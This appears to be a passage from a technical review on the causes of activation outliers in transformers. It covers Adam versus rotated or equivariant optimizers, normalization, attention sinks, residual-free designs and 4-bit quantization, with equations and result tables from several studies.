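If $Q$ is the identity matrix, OrthoAdam is ordinary Adam. Because the architecture, learning rate and number of steps can all stay the same, OrthoAdam is a cleaner test than SGD. In the 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, while perplexity rose only from 26.6 to 26.8. The outliers in this model therefore depended on Adam working along the model's own axes, which Adam did not need to do to train quickly.

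The test also differs from the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues, which used one rotation everywhere and developed outliers again in the rotated coordinates. OrthoAdam gives each array its own $Q$, so the layers share no other set of axes in which outliers could build up.

### How much adaptivity survives the rotation

OrthoAdam keeps Adam's formula, but rotation makes it adapt less to individual parameters. Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and found that the running averages of squared gradients became more alike. Adam uses these averages to set each parameter's step size, so the step sizes become more similar too.

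The random-rotation formula from earlier explains why. Let $C$ be the average of $gg^\top$ over recent steps. In rotated coordinates, the average squared gradient for coordinate $j$ is $q_j^\top C q_j$, where $q_j$ is a random direction. Its variance across coordinates, divided by its squared mean, is about 2/PR, where PR is now the participation ratio of $C$. If the gradients spread over 200 effective directions, the average squared gradients vary by only about 10% and the step sizes by about 5%. OrthoAdam is then close to running scalar-Adam separately on each array. Its low kurtosis shows that fast, normalized updates don't require outliers, but the experiment removes both the native axes and most of the variation in step size.

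Unlike Kaul and colleagues, Maes and colleagues found that rotation clearly harmed training. When they rotated all of a model's parameters together, training slowed by 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for a vision transformer, but hardly at all for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 trained significantly worse after a random rotation of all its parameters.

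The difference probably comes from how widely each rotation mixes the weights. Maes and colleagues found that rotating each layer separately did less harm than rotating all layers together, and that rotating only among the weights that lead to the same output neuron did no significant harm. OrthoAdam never mixes weights from different arrays. GPT-2 even trained faster when the rotation was computed from the main directions of each layer's gradients.

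A model with low kurtosis and a smaller maximum activation may still have the large component. A vector as long as Adam's outlier (432), pointing in a random direction of a 768-channel stream, would have a largest coordinate of about 50. The largest activation under OrthoAdam was 43.5, so the model may have kept a component almost as large as Adam's outlier and spread it over all the channels. SGD's maxima of 13 to 18 suggest that its activation vectors were shorter.

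### The first token and softmax-1

Kaul and colleagues attribute the extreme activations at the first token partly to attention. An attention head scores each token it can attend to, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head must therefore assign weight even when no token is relevant. In a left-to-right model, the first token is the only one available at every position, so it becomes the default. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the fifth token became the default instead.

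Their replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(x_j)}.$$

Softmax-1 works like ordinary softmax with an imaginary extra token whose score is always 0 and which contributes nothing to the output. If a head gives four tokens a score of −5 each, ordinary softmax assigns each a weight of 25%, while softmax-1 assigns each about 0.7% and leaves most of the attention unused.

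They tested both changes separately in a longer run of the 130-million-parameter model. The last column gives the share of cases in which a head attended most to the first token.

| Optimizer | Attention function | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 53% |
| Adam | Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42% |
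| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 2% |

Softmax-1 removed the dominance of the first token but left the kurtosis of the other tokens unchanged. OrthoAdam greatly reduced the kurtosis of the other tokens but not that of the first. Only the two methods together brought kurtosis near the Gaussian value of 3 for the first token and the others, though it remained somewhat higher.

The paper's most striking result also comes from combining the two changes. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token and from 352 to 3.0 for the other tokens. Kaul and colleagues did not report a model of that size with only one of the changes, so the result doesn't show how much OrthoAdam contributed. The largest first-token activation fell from 56,798 to 182. Spreading the original value over 2,048 channels without shortening the vector would have left a maximum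 of about 4,500, so the two changes must have made the vector much shorter in this model.

In a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters, OrthoAdam had no visible effect without softmax-1. Kurtosis at the other positions was 169.5, compared with 170.0 under Adam. The largest activations and attention patterns also matched almost exactly. This is a closer match than one would expect from two different optimizers, so the run should be repeated before anyone draws conclusions from it.

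The optimizer explanation doesn't readily account for the first token's kurtosis of 446. Softmax compares tokens, not channels, so it can't select a residual axis. These GPT-2-style models use a normalization that doesn't depend on the axes, and a fully random $Q$ treats all directions alike. By symmetry, kurtosis should then be about 3 at every position, even with ordinary softmax. Attention to the first token could explain why its activation vector becomes long, but not why so much of it lies along so few axes.

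Some part of the training must therefore still have depended on the axes. The form of $Q$ may be the cause. A complete rotation for a single 768-by-768 weight matrix would need about 350 billion entries, so a practical $Q$ has to be more structured and may not hide the axes completely. Dropout or the rounding of very large numbers could also be responsible.

### Which optimizers can distinguish the axes

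Singh (2026) gives a general test for optimizers, using a matrix $W = UV^\top$ that a model stores as two factors, $U$ and $V$. Multiplying both factors on the right by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves $W$ unchanged, since $UQQ^\top V^\top = UV^\top$, so the loss is the same for every rotated pair. Queries and keys inside an attention head have this symmetry, and the residual stream has a similar one.

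Let $G$ be the gradient for one factor. For optimizers that use only the current gradient, Singh proves that an update respects the rotation exactly when it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G,$$

where $H$ can be any matrix-valued function. One direction is easy to check. Rotating the gradient to $GQ$ leaves $GG^\top$ unchanged, because $GQQ^\top G^\top = GG^\top$, so $H$ stays the same and the update becomes $\Phi(G)Q$. A related result is that a rule which applies one fixed function to each entry separately can respect all rotations only if that function is linear. Taking the sign of each entry, as Adam effectively does on its first step, therefore fails. Optimizers with memory need a separate argument, since their stored averages have to rotate correctly too.

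| Optimizer | What it does to the gradient | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | Adds up current and past gradients | Yes |
| Scalar-Adam | Divides all entries by one shared number | Yes |
| Muon | Sets all nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1 | Yes |
| Shampoo | Rescales using matrices built from past gradients | Yes |
| Adam, RMSProp | Divide each entry by its own typical size | No |
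| Lion | Keeps only the sign of each entry of an averaged gradient | No |
| Adafactor | Estimates each entry's size from row and column averages | No |

In one experiment, Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function, but their queries and keys were rotated differently. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that began with tiny random differences. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the pairs differed only by rounding error.

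A second experiment compares two kinds of coordinate change of nearly equal size. The task was to recover a matrix from incomplete measurements using Adam. A random rotation moved the starting parameters by 1.42 times their length and changed the recovered matrix by about 33%. Reordering the coordinates and flipping some signs moved the parameters by 1.41 times their length but changed the recovered matrix only by rounding error.

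Rotating the training data slightly can change what Adam learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane. Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. When they rotated the data by 5.6 degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that separated the classes less well than the one learned by ordinary gradient descent.

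Singh studies factored weight matrices and does not measure activation kurtosis. An optimizer that fails the test can treat axes differently from other directions, but the test does not show whether large values will collect on the axes. The broken symmetry also explained only part of Adam's behavior in the matrix-recovery task, where Adam's error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. A version that restored equivariance but kept separate step sizes for different rows had an error of 0.461, which closes about 30% of the gap.

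Passing the test also gives little protection against high kurtosis if training starts from a model that already has outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon and Adam for adapting existing language models to eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two.

### From unequal treatment to a few huge channels

No one has yet explained how Adam's dependence on the axes leads to a few channels with huge activations. Adam's first step seems to have the opposite effect. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, this step changes every entry with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, up to sign. For a single training example, the change in the matrix's output therefore has the same magnitude in every channel and a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. SGD would change the output more in channels with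 larger gradients.

Outliers could still arise over many steps, because Adam's updates depend more on the consistency of a gradient's sign than on its size. Suppose one weight always has a gradient of 0.01, while another has a gradient that is randomly 1 or −1. After 1,000 steps at learning rate $\eta$, SGD moves the first weight by $10\eta$ and the second by about $32\eta$. An optimizer that uses only the gradient's sign moves the first by $1{,}000\eta$ and the second still by about $32\eta$. A small but consistent gradient on one channel could thus produce very large weights. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models acted on outlier channels. But consistent gradients on all channels would enlarge all of them equally, so this doesn't explain why only a few grow.

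Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, propose that the optimizer affects how well weight matrices mix their inputs. Mixing matters because, by a formula from independent component analysis, an equal mixture of $d$ independent signals has only $1/d$ of their excess kurtosis. A matrix that starts out orthogonal and dense mixes its inputs this way, which keeps kurtosis low. They argue that updates like Muon's approximately preserve the mixing, whereas updates based on the sign of each entry can make the matrix favor some directions. Their analysis uses sign descent as a simplified model of Adam and assumes independent coordinates, so it offers a possible mechanism but does not yet explain high kurtosis in a trained language model.

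*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) instead bounds how fast kurtosis can grow in one small step. Adam is the worst case under this bound, and SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients, does no worse. He et al. also saw smaller outliers with SOAP in language models. The argument for the bound assumes that Adam's updates concentrate along the axes, which is not true of the first step described above. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reaches the weaker conclusion that, in a theoretical model of residual networks, Gaussian starting values need not lead to Gaussian statistics after Adam's updates. This is because Adam's normalization depends nonlinearly on each coordinate's history.

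*A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) splits the squared-gradient averages of AdamW, a common version of Adam, into one factor per row and one per column of each weight matrix. At step 800, a channel's factor at the input to attention correlated strongly with its factor at the input to the MLP, but by step 10,000 the correlation had almost vanished. This complicates the idea that Adam keeps favoring the same channels throughout a network. If many layers do enlarge the same channel together, the evidence may have to come from early in training.

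According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), an extreme activation first appears at random, then grows under the influence of weight decay, and finally consolidates through competition. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step and, in its usual form, commutes with rotation, so it could affect the size of an outlier without choosing its axis. The paper concerns massive activations at single token positions, so outlier channels that are large on almost every token may develop differently.

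## 2024 to 2026: normalization, attention and residual connections as causes

An optimizer such as Adam can make some axes special, but the size of the resulting outliers also depends on the architecture. Bobby He and colleagues studied both effects. Their basic model had 130 million parameters, six blocks and a 768-channel residual stream, and they trained it with AdamW to predict computer code. Their main measure was the kurtosis of channel RMS, which is 1 when all channels have the same RMS.

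Large outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without learned gains, both when the model normalized each block's input (Pre-Norm, the usual modern choice) and when it normalized the residual stream after each addition (Post-Norm). He et al. reported peak kurtosis more than four orders of magnitude above its starting value. Kurtosis lies between 1 and 768 in this model, so it can't rise that far itself, but its distance above 1 can because that distance is close to zero in an untrained network. In one set of runs, the RMSNorm model's kurtosis peaked at about 132.

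### A block without normalization

Swapping one normalization for another doesn't show whether normalization matters at all. Simply deleting it would not be a fair test either, because transformers then train slowly or fail, and a model that has learned less may have smaller outliers for that reason alone. He and colleagues therefore designed the Outlier Protected block, which replaces the benefits of normalization by other means:

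$$h \to h + \beta_1\,\text{Attention}(h), \qquad h \to h + \beta_2\,\text{MLP}(\alpha h).$$

The factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are below 1 and shrink with the square root of the network's depth, so no single block changes the stream much. Pre-Norm has a similar effect, since the stream grows with depth while each block's input stays the same size. The optional factor $\alpha$ keeps the MLP's input at a sensible scale. The block normalizes only the queries and keys inside attention, a technique called QK-Norm. Without it, attention scores can grow until each token attends to just one other token, which destabilizes training.

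The Outlier Protected block matched the standard one in perplexity, with 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters and 13.9 for both at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the worst layer of the standard model and at about 20 with the Outlier Protected block. At 7 billion, average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600 in the standard model, while the Outlier Protected model stayed below 10 with the same loss.

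Elhage and colleagues had concluded from their single-scale RMSNorm model that normalization was not the cause. This is compatible with He and colleagues' result because Elhage and colleagues removed only the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes, whereas He and colleagues removed the rescaling of the stream itself. That rescaling can affect an outlier's size without determining which axis it lies on.

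### Kurtosis and the similarity of different tokens

He and colleagues traced the connection through an identity that relates kurtosis to the similarity between tokens' activation vectors. Rescale the table $X$ so that its average squared entry is 1, which leaves kurtosis unchanged. The matrix $X^\top X$ compares channels with one another, and $XX^\top$ compares tokens. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change its trace, so

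$$\operatorname{tr}(X^\top X\,X^\top X) = \operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top).$$

For a symmetric matrix, the trace of its square is the sum of its squared entries. The two matrices therefore have the same sum of squares. Write $A = X^\top X/n$ as before, and let $\rho_{ts} = x_t\cdot x_s/d$ be the similarity of tokens $t$ and $s$, which is their cosine similarity if all tokens have the same length. Dividing both sides by $n^2d$ and separating the diagonal of $A$ gives

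$$K_{\text{RMS}} + \frac1d\sum_{j\neq k}A_{jk}^2 = d\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t,s}\rho_{ts}^2.$$

The sum on the left can't be negative, so kurtosis is at most $d$ times the average squared similarity. In a stream of 2,048 channels, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires an average squared similarity of at least 0.49. The average similarity between tokens in the worst layer of the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model rose above 0.8, which meets this condition. Kurtosis and similarity also peaked at about the same time in training.

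High similarity allows high kurtosis but doesn't guarantee it, because the off-diagonal entries of $A$ can account for the whole sum. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument from similarity to kurtosis is not fully rigorous. They do prove that the expected kurtosis is $1 + 2\rho^2$ in the special case where the channels are independent Gaussians and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$. This matches the random-rotation baseline derived earlier, with a participation ratio of $1/\rho^2$, so it describes a stream whose axes are arbitrary. The expected kurtosis in this case never exceeds 3, so similar tokens alone can't explain a value of 1,000.

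Rotating the stream leaves the right side of the identity unchanged and only moves squared entries between the diagonal and the rest of $A$. This suggests that the architecture could affect how similar the tokens become, and the optimizer how much of that similarity ends up in individual channels. Experiments with SOAP, the rotated form of Adam mentioned earlier, support this account. Tokens were more similar in models trained with SOAP than in those trained with AdamW, but kurtosis was lower because nearly all of the sum of squared entries was off the diagonal.

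### Which parts of the block matter

The Outlier Protected block changes several things at once, so He and colleagues also built it up in steps. The table gives peak values at the second block of 130-million-parameter models, averaged over three seeds. "Similarity" is the root mean square of $\rho_{ts}$ over pairs of different tokens. The last column gives the highest kurtosis the identity allows, which is $768$ times the square of the similarity.

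| What the block normalizes | Scaled-down branches | Similarity | Kurtosis | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to queries and keys, values, MLP | No | 0.72 | 131.8 | 398 |
| Inputs to queries and keys, values, MLP | Yes | 0.47 | 46.4 | 170 |
| The same inputs, plus QK-Norm | Yes | 0.24 | 12.7 | 44 |
| Inputs to queries and keys, values, plus QK-Norm | Yes | 0.29 | 11.8 | 65 |
| Input to values, plus QK-Norm | Yes | 0.27 | 6.4 | 56 |
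| Input to queries and keys, plus QK-Norm | Yes | 0.15 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Input to queries and keys | Yes | 0.37 | 64.0 | 105 |
| QK-Norm only (Outlier Protected) | Yes | 0.17 | 4.3 | 22 |

Some pairs of rows differ in only one respect. Adding QK-Norm to a block that keeps all its other normalization lowers kurtosis from 46.4 to 12.7, so more normalization can mean smaller outliers. But removing the normalization of the values' input also lowers kurtosis, from 11.8 to 2.5. Removing QK-Norm as well then raises it to 64.0, though this figure varies widely between seeds (standard deviation 49.5). Where normalization is applied therefore appears to matter more than how much is applied.

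He and colleagues suspect that normalizing the input to the values or the MLP is harmful because it makes the block's output independent of the stream's length. Without that normalization, doubling the stream doubles what the block adds. But the model with a kurtosis of 64.0 also has this property, so the property alone can't be enough.

A separate test put one LayerNorm back into a 1.2-billion-parameter Outlier Protected model, just before the output matrix. Kurtosis and similarity rose in the last few blocks and hardly changed in the earlier ones.

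### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are extreme values at only a few token positions, unlike the outliers discussed so far, which are channels that are large on most tokens. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that these values are nearly constant and occur in a few fixed channels, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that these tokens are also attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention despite carrying little information.

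A huge value could help a model create an attention sink. If a token has one channel at 1,000 and 767 others near 1 in magnitude, RMSNorm divides the vector by about 36, which leaves the large channel at 27.7 and the others near 0.03. The next block then receives almost the same vector at this position regardless of the text, and attention heads can learn to attend to it when no other token is useful. When Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by adding learnable bias terms to attention that could serve the same purpose, the massive activations didn't form.

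*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the values appear abruptly within a single layer, and linked this to the layer's normalization and weights. This differs from the gradual accumulation across many layers that Elhage and colleagues proposed for outlier channels.

Another explanation concerns gradients. If $a_{q,1}$ is the attention that token $q$ gives to the first token and $\delta_q$ is the gradient at the attention output for token $q$, then the gradient for the first token's value vector is

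$$\sum_q a_{q,1}\,\delta_q.$$

If every token in a 1,000-token text places half its attention weight on the first token, the first token receives a total weight of 500, while later tokens receive about 0.5 each on average. The first token's value vector can therefore receive far larger gradients than the others, and these may drive the token's activations to extremes during training.

Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, weakens this link. It multiplies the attention output by a learned gate, so a head can reduce its output without relying on a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that the gate also shrinks each term in the gradient sum, even if the attention weights stay fixed. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, gating reduced first-token attention, the gradient imbalance and massive activations together, so it is hard to tell which reduction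 caused which. V-scale, a modification also described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, separates them better because it weakens gradients along the value path and suppresses massive activations while the attention sinks remain.

A few such tokens can dominate an average. For example, in texts of 512 tokens, a stream of 768 channels might have standard Gaussian values except in one channel, which reaches 1,000 on the first token of every text. Average per-token kurtosis is then only about 4.5, but the kurtosis of channel RMS is about 396. Applying RMSNorm before measuring reduces the latter to 1.003, because each first token then has the same weight as any other token.

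He and colleagues measured activations after normalization in their standard 1.2-billion-parameter language models. First tokens alone therefore can't explain the peak above 1,000, unless a learned gain made that channel's activations enormous. In their 130-million-parameter code models, they measured the residual stream before normalization, where a few tokens with large norms could affect the result much more.

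### Removing the residual connections

Ji and colleagues studied kurtosis in transformers without a residual stream, where each block replaces its input instead of adding to it.

Their earlier argument that dense mixing lowers kurtosis rests on a lemma with strict assumptions. It assumes that the coordinates of $x$ are independent, with mean 0, equal variance and the same excess kurtosis $\gamma_x$. It also assumes that the layer applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each coordinate and then an orthogonal matrix $W$ whose entries are all of similar size. Each output then has an excess kurtosis of order $\gamma_x/d$. The matrix has to be dense because the identity matrix is also orthogonal but leaves kurtosis unchanged. Each nonlinearity makes the values less Gaussian again, but the next mixing step removes most of the effect. For example, applying GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, to Gaussian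 inputs produces values with an excess kurtosis of about 3.1, which mixing over 768 coordinates reduces to 0.004.

The lemma for the residual case keeps the same assumptions about $x$ but takes $W$ to be random and independent of it, with Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$. The output is now $x + W\phi(x)$, and its excess kurtosis is of order $\gamma_x + 1/d$. In a wide layer, their exact formula simplifies to

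$$\gamma_y \approx \frac{\gamma_x}{(1+m_2)^2},$$

where $m_2$ is the average of $\phi(x)^2$. For ReLU with Gaussian inputs, $m_2 = 0.5$, so one block divides excess kurtosis by 2.25, compared with a factor of order $d$ without the residual path. The residual path preserves kurtosis in the sense that the reduction doesn't grow with width. But the formula still predicts shrinkage, so it can't explain why kurtosis rises in training. The explanation must lie in how training changes the weights, which the lemma leaves out by making them random.

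Ji and colleagues tested the idea on 24-layer models with 194 million parameters and 768 channels, trained on about 13 billion tokens. KL Shampoo is a variant of the Shampoo optimizer. Temperature scaling adjusts the sharpness of attention at each depth.

| Residual path | Optimizer | Starting weights | Temperature scaling | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AdamW | Default | No | 23,142 |
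| Yes | KL Shampoo | Default | No | 186 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | No | 114 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 115 |
| No | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 0.01 |

The last two models have the same learning rate and differ only in the residual path, so the contrast between 115 and 0.01 is strong evidence that the path matters, though it comes from one run of each model. The results also fit the independent-rotations experiment of Elhage and colleagues, in which outliers appeared only when many layers shared a basis, because layers without a residual stream no longer add to a common sum.

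These figures depend on differences in length between token vectors as well as on special axes. A single vector of 768 numbers can't have a kurtosis above 768, so a value of 23,142 must come from pooling vectors of very different lengths. By the earlier formula for pooled kurtosis, those differences contribute a factor of at least 30, which massive activations could easily produce. Ji and colleagues don't report the kurtosis of rotated copies, so it is unclear how much of the 115 depends on the axes. The value of 0.01 suggests the residual-free model had neither large differences in vector length nor strong outliers.

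The experiment also lacks a well-trained residual-free model with AdamW, which would best separate the effect of architecture from that of the optimizer. Ji and colleagues tried this combination, but its loss was still 6.48 after 20,000 steps, compared with 2.67 for their full method, and they don't report its kurtosis. Their theory predicts that sign-based updates would spoil the mixing, but the bound behind this prediction covers only a single step, and small changes from Shampoo-like updates could also add up over 50,000 steps.

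Before quantization, the residual-free model scored lower, averaging 43.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks against 45.2% for a residual model with KL Shampoo and default starting weights. With 8-bit weights and activations, the residual-free model scored higher, at 42.9% against 40.2%. The gap after quantization was larger in models with 730 million parameters, where 8-bit quantization lowered the residual model from 48.4% to 36.2% and the residual-free model only from 45.7% to 45.6%.

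### Softmax and linear attention

If softmax encourages extreme values, models without it should have fewer. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax, with GLA-1.3B, which uses gated linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair, and the gates control how quickly the summary fades. The researchers trained both models with NVFP4, a 4-bit number format.

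The excess kurtosis of the weights leveled off above 2 in the softmax model and at about 1.1 in the linear one. The difference in activations was less clear. GLA had lower activation kurtosis than another softmax model, Qwen2.5, but its activation kurtosis fluctuated over training much like that of Qwen3. Small blocks of GLA's values still had sharp local peaks, which matter for NVFP4 because the values in each block share a scale.

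Dong and colleagues found signs that softmax pushes attention scores up in Qwen3, where the largest scores rose from 4 to 10 as attention became more concentrated. But GLA had extreme values too. A gate needs an input of around −120 to erase GLA's running summary, and some gate activations reached 350. Replacing softmax may therefore move outliers to another part of the network. The two models differ in size and other details, and Dong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

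They also followed individual channels during training. The largest values moved from channel to channel early on, then settled in a small, fixed set. A model's final outlier channels may therefore be weak evidence of where its first outliers appeared.

### Changing the block and the optimizer separately

The clearest comparison of architecture with optimizer comes from He and colleagues, who trained 125-million-parameter models with three kinds of block and two optimizers. The gated block follows a 2023 design by Bondarenko and colleagues that lets attention heads do nothing. All models below used the same peak learning rate and no dropout. Kurtosis is averaged across layers, and lower perplexity is better.

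| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Switching from AdamW to SOAP reduces kurtosis about 12-fold in the standard block and 10-fold in the Outlier Protected block. Switching from the standard to the Outlier Protected block reduces it about 5-fold with AdamW and 4-fold with SOAP. Either change prevents the largest outliers, which suggests that they occur only when Adam's dependence on the axes is combined with an architecture that amplifies it. Some sign of special axes remains after either change. Expected kurtosis is at most 3 when the axes are arbitrary,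 so the value of 5.1 for the standard block with SOAP suggests that some axis dependence remains, perhaps from LayerNorm.

The paper's main comparison, of 63.4 with 14.87 in 8 bits, is less informative about causes because the block, optimizer, learning rate and dropout change at once. Removing dropout raised kurtosis in all three blocks, from 25.6 to 46.7 in the standard one, although dropout acts along the axes and so might be expected to produce outliers.

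Lowering Adam's peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 also reduced kurtosis in the 130-million-parameter models without slowing training, as did raising $\epsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator. If two weights have typical gradients of 0.001 and 0.000001, Adam gives them nearly equal steps with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, but with $10^{-4}$ the first step is about 90 times as large. A large $\epsilon$ therefore makes Adam behave more like SGD. In the 7-billion-parameter model with standard blocks, raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed training considerably. Lower kurtosis also did not always improve quantization. In the standard 125-million-parameter model, the same increase in $\epsilon$ reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but 8-bit perplexity rose from 59.0 to 216.2.

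To find out why a low learning rate helps, He et al. split each step's effect on the fourth moment into powers of the learning rate. Without momentum, most of the growth came from the squared term, which is never negative and shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls. This would explain the benefit, but with momentum the linear term dominated, so the explanation may not apply to ordinary Adam, which uses momentum.

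They found that the optimizer and normalization also affected kurtosis in a small image classifier made of MLP blocks. SGD and Adam trained it about equally fast, but Adam always produced higher kurtosis. Networks with normalization had higher kurtosis than those without it under either optimizer, although kurtosis fell during training when normalization was combined with SGD.

Adam and a standard normalized block don't always leave a model with large outliers. In a vision transformer with both, average kurtosis peaked at about 20, then fell sharply and ended lower than in the Outlier Protected version. He et al. could not attribute the difference from language models to the architecture or to AdamW, so the data or the task must also affect whether outliers persist.

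## 2025 to 2026: what high kurtosis predicts in practice

Engineers who quantize language models track kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio (MMR) because they expect outliers to cost accuracy. The expectation comes from how simple quantization chooses its step size. For integers of $b$ bits, Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, gives the step as

$$s = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

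At 4 bits, the largest coordinate is therefore 7 steps long, and every other coordinate is rounded to the nearest whole number of steps. The table shows the results for the vector $(x_1, -1.3, 0.8, -0.4, 1.0)$ at three values of $x_1$.

| $x_1$ | Step | Other four values after rounding | MMR | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.3 | −1.2, 0.9, −0.3, 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 10.5 | 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
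| 21 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 21 | 4.9 |

When $x_1$ takes its smallest value, each of the other four coordinates is off by 0.1. When it takes its largest, all four become zero, so the next layer receives only the outlier.

Any coordinate smaller than half a step, which is 1/14 of the largest coordinate, rounds to zero. Once the MMR exceeds 14, at least half of the coordinates round to zero. A random direction in 1,280 dimensions has an MMR of about 5.2, so its median coordinate is 1.3 steps long. At 8 bits the threshold is 254, which is why outliers that do little harm at 8 bits can ruin a model at 4. Kurtosis tracks the damage less closely. It is already close to its maximum of 5, so it rises only from 4.7 to 4.9 between the last two rows.

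### Changing the outliers in a finished model

Rotation is a clean test of whether outliers cause the damage, because it shrinks them without changing what the unquantized model computes. With the rotations in *QuaRot*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 99% of its zero-shot performance (its scores on tasks without worked examples) when its weights, activations and stored keys and values were all quantized to 4 bits. But according to *OffQ* (2026), rotated activations still vary too much for reliable 4-bit quantization. Its method turns the remaining outliers into offsets shared by a group of channels, which the integer format can absorb.

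Giving channels separate step sizes is another such test. Kaliaperumal fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Kurtosis rose from 9 at the embeddings to 271 at layer 11, and 8-bit quantization with one step size per tensor cut accuracy from 89.66% to 54.33%. Splitting the channels into four groups with separate step sizes raised accuracy to 86.18%, so the shared step size caused most of the loss.

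Clipping the largest values made accuracy worse. It was about 50.54% at every clipping threshold, and 49.46% with two channel groups. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the model gave every question the same answer in one case and the opposite answer in the other. Kaliaperumal concludes that the largest channels carry meaningful information. But clipping would also reduce accuracy if a channel held a large constant that later layers had adapted to, as in the earlier experiments that set outlier channels to zero. The study covers one model, one task and one random seed.

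### Training models without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers from forming. Their method makes three changes to a Llama-style model:

- Muon replaces Adam for most of the weights.
- Each normalization layer has one learned scale instead of one per channel.
- A learned matrix follows the embedding, and another precedes the output matrix.

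Adam still trains the embeddings, because using Muon for them would slow training by a further 6%. The extra matrices let the model spread any outliers from the embeddings over all channels, and they can be merged into the neighboring matrices after training.

The models in the table have 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Each score is an average over ten benchmarks, and the 4-bit scores are for models with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. The last column shows scores with a Hadamard rotation added inside the MLPs. This is a fixed rotation whose matrix entries all have the same magnitude.

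| Optimizer | Single-scale norm | Embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | 4-bit score, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Muon | No | No | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.4 | 38.6 |
| Muon, embeddings too | No | No | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| Muon | No | Yes | 703.23 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 36.3 |
| Muon | Yes | No | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
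| Muon | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 39.1 |

The full method removed nearly all of the excess kurtosis. It scored 11.4 points higher than Adam at 4-bit precision and almost the same at 16-bit. This comparison doesn't show how much Muon contributed, because the method also made two architectural changes. Replacing Adam with Muon alone left kurtosis at 1,575. Adding single-scale normalization then produced most of the improvement, lowering kurtosis to 67 and raising the 4-bit score from 29.4 to 36.6. Park and colleagues report no Adam model with both architectural changes, and such a model might have scored nearly as well.

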